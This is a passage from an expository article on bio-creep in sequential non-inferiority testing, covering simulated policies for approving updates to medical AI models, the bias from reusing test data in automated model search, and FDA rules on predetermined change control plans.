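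Fleming also points out an inconsistency in wide margins. Doctors who would welcome a 3-point gain as an important advance can't also dismiss a 10-point loss as unimportant. A software company makes the same mistake if it advertises a 2-point gain in sensitivity but tests its updates with a 5-point margin.

### How often a chain of trials goes wrong

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated chains of 11 trials. The first trial compared a drug with placebo, and patients on placebo had 1.5 times the event rate of patients on the drug. Each of the ten non-inferiority trials that followed required the new drug to keep at least half of the control's effect. The control was the approved drug with the highest estimated effect. They called a drug ineffective if the event rate on placebo was at most 1.1 times the rate on the drug, and harmful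 if the placebo did better.

When the constancy assumption held, bio-creep was rare. If new drugs were on average somewhat weaker than the first, 0.6% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug. In the most pessimistic setting, 6.0% did, falling to 1.0% when each trial ran until 500 events instead of 100.

Results were much worse when the drugs worked in a shrinking share of patients, from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. Up to 16.3% of chains then led to approval of an ineffective drug, and up to 4.9% to approval of a harmful one. Larger trials gave less protection here, and even with 500 events the figure for ineffective drugs reached 10.2%. The chains that went wrong also tended to start with a trial that overstated the drug's benefit by chance, and that error carried over into every later trial. In one setting, the first trial's estimate of the event rate on placebo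 was about 1.9 times the rate on the drug in those chains, compared with 1.7 in the others.

*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) reaches a less reassuring conclusion because it defines harm differently. It considers diseases such as pneumonia, where a new antibiotic that keeps only part of the best drug's effect would harm patients. By that standard, the risk of bio-creep may be great even when the constancy assumption holds. The paper recommends always using the best available treatment as the control. Its definition of harm suits predictive models better, since a cancer detector that has lost a tenth of its sensitivity is still far better than guessing but no longer does the job a regulator approved it for.

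It is hard to tell whether bio-creep has happened with real drugs. *New Drug Approval* (2010), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covered 175 new drug applications. The FDA had approved 18 of those drugs based on non-inferiority trials, most often with a margin of 10%. FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010) summarized the review as finding no evidence of bio-creep. This is weak reassurance because, as GAO notes, a chain of trials without placebo groups cannot show how much the latest drug still differs from a placebo. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, which examined registered and published trials, concluded that their margins do not prevent a decline on average.

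FDA officials described one safeguard to GAO. If a drug is approved through a non-inferiority trial, later trials will most likely keep using the old control unless the new drug proved superior to it. In one case, FDA reviewers recorded that a drug they had approved would be unsuitable as a control in future trials.

Careless trials weaken this kind of protection. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. That drug then sets a lower standard for the next trial. Wrong labels have the same effect on a chain of model updates, because they make the loss of performance at each step look smaller than it is.

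### Why software is more exposed

A drug company needs years and a new group of patients for each trial, while a software developer can retrain a model every month. Feng and colleagues conclude that this makes the risk of bio-creep higher for models than for drugs. The developer also sees how earlier versions performed before proposing the next one, and can adapt the proposals to the test. Some developers accept a decline for a good reason, such as wanting a simpler or cheaper model that uses fewer input variables.

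Frequent testing adds a separate problem, which would exist even if every test used the same fixed reference model. Each test has some chance of passing a bad candidate, and the chances accumulate. If a developer proposes 20 candidates that are all worse by exactly the margin, and tests each at the 5% level, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Selecting updates by validation score makes the problem worse. In Sunaryono's five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that teams would have accepted because the validation score rose did not improve performance on separate data. If each accepted update carries that risk independently, a series of five has a 49% to 77% chance of including at least one false improvement.

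### Comparing with the last model or the first

Feng and colleagues studied policies that decide on updates automatically, without a new review by the regulator. At each time point the developer proposes a model, and the policy compares it with one or more approved models on data collected after deployment. Under their acceptability rule, the proposed model must be non-inferior on every endpoint and better on at least one.

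Two simple policies run each test at the 5% level and differ only in the reference model:

- Reset compares the candidate with the last approved model.
- Baseline compares the candidate with the first approved model.

The table of five updates uses the Reset policy. Baseline would have stopped that decline, but it does not account for improvements since the first model. If updates have raised sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.90, Baseline with a margin of 0.05 still allows a candidate with a sensitivity of 0.76, provided that its specificity is better than the first model's. Patients who have had the better version would have reason to object, though a manufacturer might reply that the law only requires a device to beat care without the software.

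### Comparing with every approved model on a fixed error budget

The third policy, BAC, is named after the bad approval count. Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with at least one previously approved model. Update 3 in the table is therefore a bad approval, although it is only 0.02 worse than update 2. The policy limits the expected number of bad approvals within a sliding window. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 and the window covered 15 time points.

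BAC works as follows:

1. It compares the candidate with the oldest approved model first, and moves to the next one only if the candidate passes. The candidate has to pass every comparison, so each can use the full error level that the policy has assigned to that candidate.
2. If the data are inconclusive, BAC tests again as more arrive, up to a maximum waiting time. It uses a method that allows for the repeated checks. If BAC approves another model in the meantime, the candidate must pass a comparison with that model too.
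3. Each candidate's error level comes out of a budget of 0.2. The budget regains that amount once the candidate's test has dropped out of the window.

Splitting the budget evenly over 15 candidates allows an error level of about 1.3% for each, compared with 5% under Reset. A developer who uses more of it on early candidates has less for later ones until the window moves forward.

The length of the window is a compromise. With an infinite window, the policy never recovers any of the budget it uses, so the error levels shrink until almost nothing can pass. With a window of 15 months and one proposal a month, the limit of 0.2 applies to each window, and about 0.8 bad approvals could still be expected over five years, so errors accumulate more slowly but do not stop accumulating.

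The fourth policy, BABR, limits the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements. It keeps a list of benchmarks, and an approved model joins the list only if a superiority test shows that it is better than the previous benchmark. Each new benchmark in the window adds 0.2 to the error budget, so a developer whose models keep improving can test later candidates less strictly. Feng and colleagues chose not to reward approvals alone, because a developer could collect them by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable replacements for the other.

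### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 0.05 on sensitivity and specificity. They designed the first to cause bio-creep over 200 time points, using the candidates already described, which were alternately worse in sensitivity and in specificity. The second covered 100 time points. Its candidates improved for the first 15, then alternated between ten time points of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average number of updates approved and the final performance.

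| Policy | Steady decline: updates | Steady decline: sensitivity / specificity | Rise and fall: updates | Rise and fall: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.788 / 0.787 | 0 | 0.697 / 0.697 |
| Reset | 8.9 | 0.715 / 0.719 | 2.7 | 0.801 / 0.801 |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 0.779 / 0.778 | 42.4 | 0.749 / 0.749 |
| BAC | 1.0 | 0.778 / 0.781 | 1.9 | 0.799 / 0.799 |
| BABR | 0.9 | 0.777 / 0.782 | 1.9 | 0.799 / 0.799 |

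In the steady decline, Reset approved only about nine of the 200 candidates, yet the final model missed about a third more cases and raised about a third more false alarms than the original. Baseline was almost as safe as BAC and BABR.

The second simulation reversed the results for the two simple policies, Baseline and Reset. The first model was weak and nearly every proposed update was better than it, so Baseline approved 42 updates, including many that were worse than the version in use. Reset did as well as the two stricter policies, BAC and BABR. Only those two did well in both simulations, which matters because a regulator can't know in advance which kind of developer it is dealing with.

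BAC and BABR made no bad approvals in 50 runs of each simulation, but that result is still consistent with a failure in about 6% of runs. The developer in the first simulation follows a pattern designed to defeat Reset, and Feng and colleagues consider the second simulation more realistic.

### What caution costs

Strict policies block bad updates but also delay good ones. Feng and colleagues measured this delay by averaging performance over the whole run, which lowers a policy's score for every period in which patients have an older model than necessary. In one simulation, the developer retrained the same kind of model as data accumulated. In the other, every candidate was 4 points better than the approved model on both endpoints. The table also includes a policy that approves every update.

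| Policy | Retraining on more data: average sensitivity | Large improvements: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Baseline | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| Reset | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| BABR | 0.825 | 0.757 |
| BAC | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| No updates | 0.574 | 0.682 |

All the policies that allowed updates ended with nearly the same sensitivity, between 0.95 and 0.96 in the first case and about 0.80 in the second, so caution delayed the gains without much reducing them. With large improvements, BAC's average sensitivity was 1.8 points below Reset's over 20 time points. In the steady decline, Reset's average was 2.7 points below the unchanged model's over 200 time points, and the gap was 7 points at the end. Accepting a temporary loss of 1.8 points to avoid a lasting one seems reasonable, unless the developer has a long record of real improvements.

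Refusing all updates was by far the worst policy when models were improving, so a locked model is not necessarily the safe choice for someone worried about bio-creep.

### When the ranking of models changes

The BAC and BABR guarantees assume that the patients and the data source stay the same. Feng and colleagues tested this assumption with models whose performance rose and fell in a regular cycle. On average, each candidate was worse than the approved model.

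When the candidate and the approved model rose and fell together, BAC still worked, approving almost nothing and ending level with the unchanged model. When their cycles were out of step, an otherwise worse candidate was temporarily better than the approved model, and BAC approved some of these candidates on data that soon went out of date. At the end of the run, sensitivity and specificity were about 0.63 with BAC and 0.77 with the unchanged model. That 14-point gap overstates the harm, because the run ended when the old model was doing well. Averaged over the whole run, the figures were 0.69 and 0.71, so BAC still did worse than leaving the model alone, even though it was designed to prevent decline.

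Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of models is reasonably stable before using either policy. They also doubt that any fully automatic policy can limit errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, does not assume that the population stays constant. Her method starts with many approval strategies, from very cautious to very trusting, and gives more weight to those that would have done well on the data so far. It can also combine several versions of the model into a weighted average instead of approving only one.

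The main safeguard is that the software may abstain, leaving the doctor to decide without a prediction. Each abstention has a fixed cost δ, on the same scale as the cost of a wrong prediction. Feng proves that the average loss over the whole period stays below

δ + ε

where ε is a non-inferiority margin. If δ is 0.20 and ε is 0.05, for example, the average loss cannot exceed 0.25, whatever the developer proposes. In simulations and on real data, the method abstained more when performance often dropped, and approved updates quickly when the data were stable.

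The cost of abstaining serves much the same purpose as the placebo in a drug trial, because it represents care without the software. This ties the margin to something outside the series of models. But the limit applies to an average over time, so the software can do worse than δ + ε for a while if it does better at other times. The method also requires a known limit on how fast the data change, and correct labels for a fresh sample of patients at every step. A hospital that learns only after two years whether a patient had cancer could not apply it monthly.

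The FDA began working on this problem with Feng's university in December 2020. According to the FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, the project looks for ways to approve updates that protect a model against decay, and to approve frequent small updates by reusing one test dataset.

### Limiting errors does not limit permitted losses

Later work has mostly tried to control the total error rate over an unlimited series of updates. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) considers AI systems that analyse study data and keep changing. Its test compares each version's rate of false positive findings with a fixed ceiling. If every proposed version is slightly over the ceiling, repeated checks at 95% confidence will eventually let one through. By the formula above, this becomes more likely than not after 14 versions, or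 after about 140 if the checks use 99.5% confidence. The paper's method instead keeps the chance of ever deploying such a version below a set level, 0.5% in its example.

Balachandran's DISCERN can do something similar by giving each successive audit a smaller share of one error budget. *Pay Only for Disagreement* says that this rules out bio-creep in the sense that it prevents any false verdict. It does not prevent the decline in the table of five updates. Each of those updates really is within 0.05 of its predecessor, so the model loses 0.10 in total even though all five verdicts are correct.

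To limit the total loss with this kind of comparison, the developer would have to divide both the margin and the error rate among the updates. A total allowance of 0.05 spread over five updates gives each a margin of 0.01. If the two versions disagree on 7% of cancers, a test with that margin needs about 5,500 cancers, compared with 220 for a margin of 0.05. Testing against an older model requires far fewer cancers.

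### Which model should be the reference?

Fleming notes that a drug's approval does not by itself make it a suitable control for the next trial. Likewise, deciding whether a candidate model may go into use is separate from deciding whether it becomes the standard for later candidates. Reset goes wrong because it combines the two decisions.

*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled data. The equivalent for a predictive model is to keep the first approved version in the comparison. This sets a minimum standard for the whole series, but that standard may be low. The first model may also perform worse over time, as Google's mammography software did, and any candidate adjusted to the newer images would then easily beat it on specificity.

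The practice that FDA officials described to GAO is a better starting point, because the reference model stays the same until a new version proves superior to it. The table compares the choices for a model whose sensitivity has risen from 0.80 to 0.90 and that then goes through five more updates with a margin of 0.05. It leaves out the effect of testing errors.

| Candidate must be non-inferior to | Lowest sensitivity allowed after five more updates | Main weakness |
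|---|---|---|
| The last approved model | 0.65 | Losses add up |
| The first approved model | 0.75 | All progress can be lost |
| Every approved model | 0.85 | Good candidates must pass more tests |
| The last model proven superior | 0.85 | Gains too small to prove do not count |

The last two rows give the same floor only if a test has confirmed the rise to 0.90. If the model improved one point at a time and no single step was significant, the reference would still be the old model with a sensitivity of 0.80. A developer can reduce this problem by testing each new version for superiority over the reference model, so that several small gains eventually add up to one that a test can detect. BABR's benchmarks work this way.

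Comparing a candidate with every approved model avoids the problem. A drug trial with ten control groups would be impractical, but a developer can easily run ten old versions of a model on the same labelled cases. The old versions must still work, so a model that needs a blood test or scanner setting the hospital no longer uses can't be included. Running the old versions on new cases also avoids the error that Everson-Stewart and Emerson found in their chains of trials, where one lucky early estimate made every later test easier to pass.

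When the patients or the equipment have changed, an old version's past performance is a poor guide to how well it would work now, so the comparison should use recent cases. Those cases also need to be new to the developer, because the error guarantees for BAC and BABR depend on testing every candidate on data collected after the developer proposed it. In the simulation of steady decline, this required at least 200 new labelled cases at every time point.

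## Reusing a test set and choosing among candidates

The BAC and BABR policies need new labelled cases for every candidate, which many developers can't get. Labelled medical data are expensive, so manufacturers would like to test each update on the same cases. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, a page about the agency's own research, warns that developers who use a test set repeatedly can overfit a model to it, which makes the results too optimistic. The same problem arises in a single round of testing if a developer tries many candidates on the test cases and submits the best one.

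### Choosing the candidate on the test data

The error rate of a non-inferiority test applies to one candidate that the developer chose without looking at the test cases. In the earlier example with 1,000 cancers, the standard error of the difference in sensitivity was 0.84 points. Suppose a developer tests 16 candidates on those cancers, and each is truly 3 points worse than the reference model, exactly the margin. If the errors in the 16 estimates are independent, the largest error in a candidate's favor averages 1.77 standard errors, so the candidate with the best score appears, on average, only about 1.5 points worse. The chance that at least one of the 16 passes is 33%, compared with 2.5% for a single candidate.

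Zhang and colleagues simulated this kind of search with up to 100 candidates and 2,048 test cases. Every candidate had a true loss of 0.0205 against a margin of 0.02, so any release was a mistake. When the developer could release any candidate that passed at the 5% level, a search through 100 candidates ended in a wrong release in 97.5% of trials. Testing each candidate at 0.05%, which is 5% divided by 100, reduced this to 3.0%. The uncorrected result implies that each candidate had about a 3.6% chance of passing, so 20 candidates would have produced a wrong release about half the time.

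The simulation exaggerates the danger. Its candidates made independent errors, whereas retrained versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so 100 of them have fewer separate chances to pass by luck. The candidates were also barely worse than the margin allowed. If their true loss had been 0.03, the search would have released one less than 1% of the time. With the same loss but only 128 test cases, it would have released one more than 60% of the time. Selection can hide a loss only if the loss is not much larger than the sampling error, so it is most harmful when the test set is small.

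Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much reusing a test set inflates scores when language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

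Reusing the test set can also put good candidates at a disadvantage. If the reference model was selected partly through luck on the same cases, its score on them is too high, and an equally good candidate without that luck looks worse. This may explain why, with 16 questions, the measured gain from changes accepted against such a reference exceeded the true gain by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 points Hu and Tang expected on fresh questions.

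Zhang and colleagues list three ways to search without inflating the error rate:

- The developer chooses one candidate on separate development data and tests only that one, at the full 5%.
- The developer fixes the order of the candidates in advance, tests each at the full 5% and stops at the first failure.
- The developer divides the 5% among all the candidates.

Dividing the error rate among 100 candidates raises the multiplier in the decision rule from 1.645 to 3.29. The test then needs about 2.8 times as many cases to give a candidate as good as the approved model an 80% chance of passing. Choosing one candidate on development data avoids this increase, but if that candidate fails and the developer repairs it, testing it again requires either new data or a method designed for repeated tests.

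### Counting every possible history

Feng, Pennello and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, and the FDA developed a four-step method of this kind in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022).

1. After each test, the developer learns only whether the candidate passed. Scores, p-values and confidence intervals stay hidden, because a developer could use them to fit later candidates to the test cases.
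2. The method treats the possible histories as a branching tree. The second candidate may depend on whether the first passed, so there are two possible second candidates, four possible third ones, and so on. For T updates, the tree contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1 possible tests. Three updates give 7 and fifteen give 32,767.
3. The method limits the chance of approving even one unacceptable candidate anywhere in the tree. The simplest way is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate equally among all the possible tests.
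4. After an approval, the method passes that test's share of the error rate on to later candidates.

Only T of the possible tests take place, but the correction has to cover the whole tree because the test data help determine which path the developer follows. An ordinary test is still valid at every branch because, for any fixed strategy, the candidate there depends only on the approvals before it. The remaining problem is to correct for running many tests.

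Passing on the share after an approval doesn't increase the probability of at least one wrong approval. If the approval was correct, no error has occurred and the share is still available. If it was wrong, an error has already occurred, so a second one doesn't change that probability.

The table shows the effect for three updates with a total error rate of 10%. As in the simulations, 80% of an approved test's share of the error rate goes to the next candidate. If that candidate fails, 80% of the remainder goes to the one after it.

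| Results so far | Level for the next test, Bonferroni | Level when shares pass on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.43% | 1.43% |
| Passed | 1.43% | 2.57% |
| Passed, passed | 1.43% | 3.49% |
| Passed, failed | 1.43% | 1.66% |
| Failed, passed | 1.43% | 2.57% |
| Failed, failed | 1.43% | 1.43% |

No test is stricter than under the plain Bonferroni correction, and the overall error rate is still controlled. A developer who is confident about every update can assign the whole 10% to the first candidate and pass all of it on after each approval. Every candidate is then tested at 10% until one fails, which leaves nothing for later tests. This is the same as testing candidates in a fixed order.

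Two refinements allow a milder correction when candidates are similar, because testing two nearly identical models is less likely to produce a lucky pass than testing two unrelated ones. The first measures the similarity among the candidates tested since the last approval. In the second, the developer writes down an exact updating plan in advance, such as retraining the same model as data arrive. The closer the real candidates stay to that plan, the milder the correction. Nobody learns how the planned models perform on the test set, because that would reveal more about the test data.

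### What the method gains over Bonferroni

In their first simulation, Feng and colleagues modelled a developer who tries to exploit the test set. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer adjusted the weights of irrelevant variables up or down and kept going in any direction that passed the test. The developer tried 50 changes on a test set of only 100 cases.

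When each change was tested at the 10% significance level without correction, the developer got at least one worse model approved in 75% of runs. The final test results implied that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. The developer saw only pass or fail, so hiding the scores isn't enough by itself to prevent wrong approvals. All the corrected methods kept the chance of a wrong approval within 10%.

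The second simulation measured how many good updates each method approved. The developer retrained a model on a growing dataset and could test up to 15 updates on the same 800 cases. The plain Bonferroni correction approved about 2 updates on average. Passing on the shares raised this to 4.5, allowing for similarity among the candidates raised it to 5, and using an advance plan raised it to 5.5. The final model had an average AUC of 0.80 with the advance plan and 0.75 with Bonferroni. Most of the increase in approvals came from passing on the shares, which is the simplest of the three improvements.

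The methods ranked the same way on real data from intensive care, where the model predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. The differences were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off. These tests all required a gain in AUC over the original model, and the required gain rose by 0.01 after each approval. The method also works with non-inferiority tests, since it needs only a p-value from each test, but the experiments don't show how many updates it would approve if some loss in performance were allowed.

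A developer learns little about what to fix from a pass-or-fail result. The FDA's page describes an alternative called Thresholdout, which reduces the bias from reuse but makes the performance estimates less certain. Feng and colleagues say that methods of this type, which add random noise to the results, need test sets too large for many medical uses.

The full tree also becomes unmanageable when an automated system proposes hundreds of updates. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, instead group histories by their number of approvals. With one candidate per round, there are 2^199 possible histories before round 200, but only 19,701 have exactly two approvals. Their method, REUSE, gives more of the error rate to early rounds and to histories with few approvals.

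They tested it on a system in which a language model proposed changes to a classifier of forest types. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round, all tested on the same 2,000 cases. They then checked every accepted update on 50,000 other cases.

| Rule | Updates accepted per run | Accepted updates that brought no gain, all 30 runs | Final gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
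| Keep the best candidate if it scores higher | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Divide 5% equally among all 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The equal division in the second row doesn't account for the branching histories, yet it was still too strict to make much progress. REUSE ended with nearly the same model as the simplest rule after a quarter as many updates. The simplest rule's final model was still good, although nearly one in five of its updates brought no gain. Hu and Tang similarly found that, over whole runs, none of the stricter rules they tried beat keeping whatever scored better.

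Whether wrong approvals matter depends on who uses the intermediate versions. If only the final model goes into use, a developer can search with a loose rule and then run one non-inferiority test on fresh cases. If a hospital installs each version, patients are exposed to every wrong approval, even if a later update corrects it.

### Demanding a gain instead of tolerating a loss

Some developers set a margin in the opposite direction, requiring a minimum gain g before they replace the reference model. The null hypothesis becomes d ≤ g, and the candidate passes if the lower confidence limit is above g instead of −Δ. The table compares the rules for the example with 1,000 cancers, using the 1.96 multiplier and a standard error of 0.84 points throughout.

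| Rule | Estimate needed (points) | Chance of passing: no real change | Chance of passing: 1 point worse | Chance of passing: 3 points better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate a loss of 3 points | −1.35 | 95% | 66% | 100% |
| Demand any gain | +1.65 | 2.5% | 0.1% | 95% |
| Demand a gain of 0.5 points | +2.15 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 85% |

Sunaryono's BRIDGE is a rule of this kind for models that use tabular data. It also accounts for selection by dividing the labelled data into three parts. It picks the best of 173 variants using two parts, measures that variant's gain on the third, and repeats this until each part has been used once for measurement. It then resamples the combined results 20,000 times to estimate how much the gain varies. The update passes if at least 95% of the resampled gains in F1 score exceed 0.005.

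On 11 new datasets, 19.1% of the updates accepted because of a higher validation score were false improvements, meaning they tied with the reference model or did worse on separate data. With BRIDGE the share was 1.1%. Sunaryono also tested the rule with parts switched off. Requiring a minimum gain alone lowered the share only to 10.2%, so it does not make up for choosing and judging on the same data. The other two parts together, without the minimum gain, lowered the share to 2.8%. The minimum gain mattered more in another collection of 11 datasets, where adding it to the other parts cut the share from 8.9% to 1.2%.

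BRIDGE also rejects many good updates. Per 100 decisions, it accepted about 25 updates that truly gained more than 0.005, compared with about 60 under the simple rule. Setting aside a third of the selection data for a single final test kept false improvements almost as rare, at 1.3%, but accepted only 14 updates per 100 decisions in total, compared with 26 under BRIDGE. BRIDGE's advantage over this simpler approach is therefore its better use of scarce labels.

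In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) studied what happens without a minimum gain. A language model repeatedly edited its own instructions for six types of arithmetic and geometry task, starting from instructions that were already good. Each decision used 50 fresh questions per task type, and the margin was a multiple of the standard error.

| Minimum gain on the average score | Accepted edits that brought no gain | Runs in which the average fell by more than 2 points | Average total gain (points) |
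|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 of 120 (45%) | 7 of 10 | 3.7 |
| 1 standard error | 9 of 39 (23%) | 0 of 10 | 3.4 |
| 2 standard errors | 4 of 12 (33%) | 0 of 10 | 1.3 |

A margin of one standard error removed most of the useless edits with almost no loss of progress. Doubling the margin eliminated most of the progress, and the 12 edits accepted under that rule are too few to show whether the share of useless ones really rose. A margin large enough to guarantee that no accepted edit lowers the average would be impractical with small samples. In simulations with 100 questions per task type, that margin was 19 points, and the system accepted one edit in 18,000 runs.

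### When to use each kind of margin

The margin should require a minimum gain if the candidate's only advantage is better accuracy, and allow some loss if the candidate is cheaper, faster or compatible with a new scanner. The size of the minimum gain can reflect the work and expense of replacing a model already in use, such as finding new cut-offs for the tuberculosis software.

*TAME* sets its minimum gain by the sampling error, which is reasonable because noisier data then make the rule stricter. Setting a tolerated loss the same way would make the rule looser when data are noisier, as they are for small subgroups.

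Under a rule that demands a gain, a model that passes by chance is usually about as good as the old one, but under a non-inferiority rule it can be worse than the agreed margin allows. Developers who use automated search over many candidates therefore have more reason to demand a gain, as well as to keep the final test data separate.

Many updates need both kinds of margin, because a candidate can improve on average and fail on something important. Hamm and Zhang combine a minimum gain on the average with a largest permitted loss of 5 points for each task type. In a separate experiment, they did 30 runs without limits on individual task types. In 13 runs, the score on some type fell at some stage more than 20 points below its starting level, although the average had risen. All these losses had disappeared by the end of the run, so checking only the final version would have missed them. In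 30 runs that measured the permitted loss against either the starting score or the best score so far, no task type fell that far. Measuring against the fixed starting score also prevents bio-creep.

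## What regulators ask of updated AI devices

A company that sells diagnostic software in the United States has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a major change. The FDA asks for many of the safeguards already described, including criteria fixed in advance and test data that the developers have not used. The company proposes the margin, and FDA reviewers accept it or ask for changes. The margin is often not made public.

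### Clearance by comparison with an older device

In the US, the usual route to market for software of moderate risk is 510(k) clearance. The company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Both must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval instead, and new kinds of device without a predicate can use the De Novo route.

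Substantial equivalence is a legal judgement, and a company can support it with a non-inferiority test or other evidence. The predicate for an update is often the company's own earlier version. Once the FDA clears the update, that version can serve as the predicate for the next one, so a series of clearances can work like the Reset policy, which compares each candidate only with the last approved model.

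Not every change needs a new 510(k). FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, summarises the existing rules. A company may need a new one if a software change creates or alters a risk of significant harm, changes a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affects the device's clinical performance. The FDA expected these rules to cover many updates that involve retraining on new data.

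### The predetermined change control plan

The same paper proposed a way to avoid repeated reviews. A company would describe its future changes in the original submission, along with the method for testing them. If the FDA accepted the plan, the company could make those changes without a new submission. This proposal became the predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

The FDA warned in 2019 that it might need new legal powers, and Congress granted them in a 2022 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The agency published draft guidance in April 2023, the final *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in December 2024, and an updated version in August 2025.

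The FDA's final policy is narrower than its original idea. In 2019 it was considering plans that would extend a device to new uses, such as from adults to children. Now changes must stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA advises companies to list only a limited number of specific changes that they can test.

If an update fails the criteria in an authorised plan, the company must not release it under that plan. Significant changes that depart from the plan will probably need a new submission, and selling the changed device without one would generally be illegal. A margin written into a plan is therefore more binding than one in a research protocol, which investigators can abandon at some risk to their reputation.

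### What a plan has to say about acceptance criteria

In a plan, the company describes the changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks, both individually and together. The testing part must include the endpoints, statistical tests and acceptance criteria.

The FDA lists questions for manufacturers to consider, including what clinical considerations they used to develop the criteria and how they will keep a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity, from causing an unacceptable loss in another, such as specificity. Another question is whether mistakes in the reference labels tend to coincide with the software's own mistakes, which would make the software look better than it is.

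There is no equivalent of M1 and M2, which the FDA expects in drug trials. The FDA does not name a numerical margin either. Its examples are invented and use letters in place of most numbers:

| Device | Purpose of the update | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms | Significantly fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a non-inferiority margin of z% |
| Shoulder ultrasound aid | Better detection | Significantly higher sensitivity and specificity |
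| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Better detection | Sensitivity rises from x% to z% |
| Cancer imaging system | Faster detection | Faster, with sensitivity and specificity above a set level |

The FDA adds that a real plan should contain specific criteria whenever possible. The examples do fit the purpose of each update. They require a gain when the update is meant to improve accuracy, and allow limited losses when it is meant to bring some other benefit.

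The patient monitor example is ambiguous, however. The update passes because its "mean sensitivity estimate was statistically within" the margin, which could mean that the lower confidence limit is above the margin or just that the estimate is. Only the first would be a non-inferiority test.

### Which earlier version counts

The FDA wants companies to compare each update with both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original guards against bio-creep, the build-up of small losses over successive updates, because it can limit the total loss in performance to one margin below the original.

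Comparing an update with both the original device and the latest version is a weaker rule than comparing it with every approved version, because a series of small permitted losses can still cancel every gain made since the original. In the patient monitor example, the company compares sensitivity only with the original device, so a single update could lose all earlier gains in sensitivity.

For 510(k) devices, Congress also requires a company that uses a device with a PCCP as a predicate to compare its own device with the version that the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. An unreviewed update therefore cannot lower the standard for the next clearance. But if a company later obtains a new 510(k) for the modified device, that version becomes an eligible predicate. If the new clearance also resets what counts as the original device, performance could fall by up to one margin under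 each plan.

### Test data, second attempts and subgroups

Companies must keep test data separate from the data used to train and adjust a model, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals. The FDA does not forbid reusing test data, but it asks how companies will keep developers from learning too much about it. Feng, Pennello and colleagues, some of whom work at the FDA, have published methods for this, but the agency does not prescribe one.

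A company must record a failed test and hold back the update unless it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, in which case it may test again. Retesting is sensible if, for example, a server fault corrupted the images, but companies look for faults more eagerly after a failure than after a success. If a candidate is worse by exactly the margin, and each test has a 2.5% error rate, two independent attempts raise its chance of passing to 4.9%.

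The FDA asks companies to identify high-risk subgroups and explain how they will test them. The data should reflect the intended patients in characteristics such as sex, age, race and severity of disease. The FDA sets no minimum number of cases per group and does not specify whether an update must be non-inferior in each group or only overall.

Plans can also allow different versions at different hospitals, each adapted to local patients. This makes testing harder because each hospital has fewer cases. A programme that screens 20,000 women a year might see 100 cancers. If the old and new versions disagree on 7% of them, a year's cases give 80% power only for margins of about 7.4 percentage points or more. A plan for local updates would need several years of cases, a wider margin, or evidence from other hospitals, which may not apply locally.

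### Three updates to mammography software

After clearing a device, the FDA publishes the company's summary of its 510(k) submission. Summaries of three recent updates show how differently companies test a new version. All three products mark suspicious areas on mammograms for radiologists.

| Update | Compared with | Criterion in the summary | Results in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saige-Dx (2025) | Previous version | Non-inferiority, margin not given | None |
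| MammoScreen 4 (2025) | Version 2, on an older scanner | Lower limit of the difference above zero | AUC for both versions |
| Lunit INSIGHT MMG 1.1.10 (2026) | A fixed AUC | Lower limit above 0.903 | AUC for the new version only |

US rules for this class of software require evidence that doctors read mammograms better with it than without it. That improvement could serve as M1, and part of it could serve as the margin for an update, but none of these summaries reports how large the improvement was.

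#### Saige-Dx: non-inferior by an unknown margin

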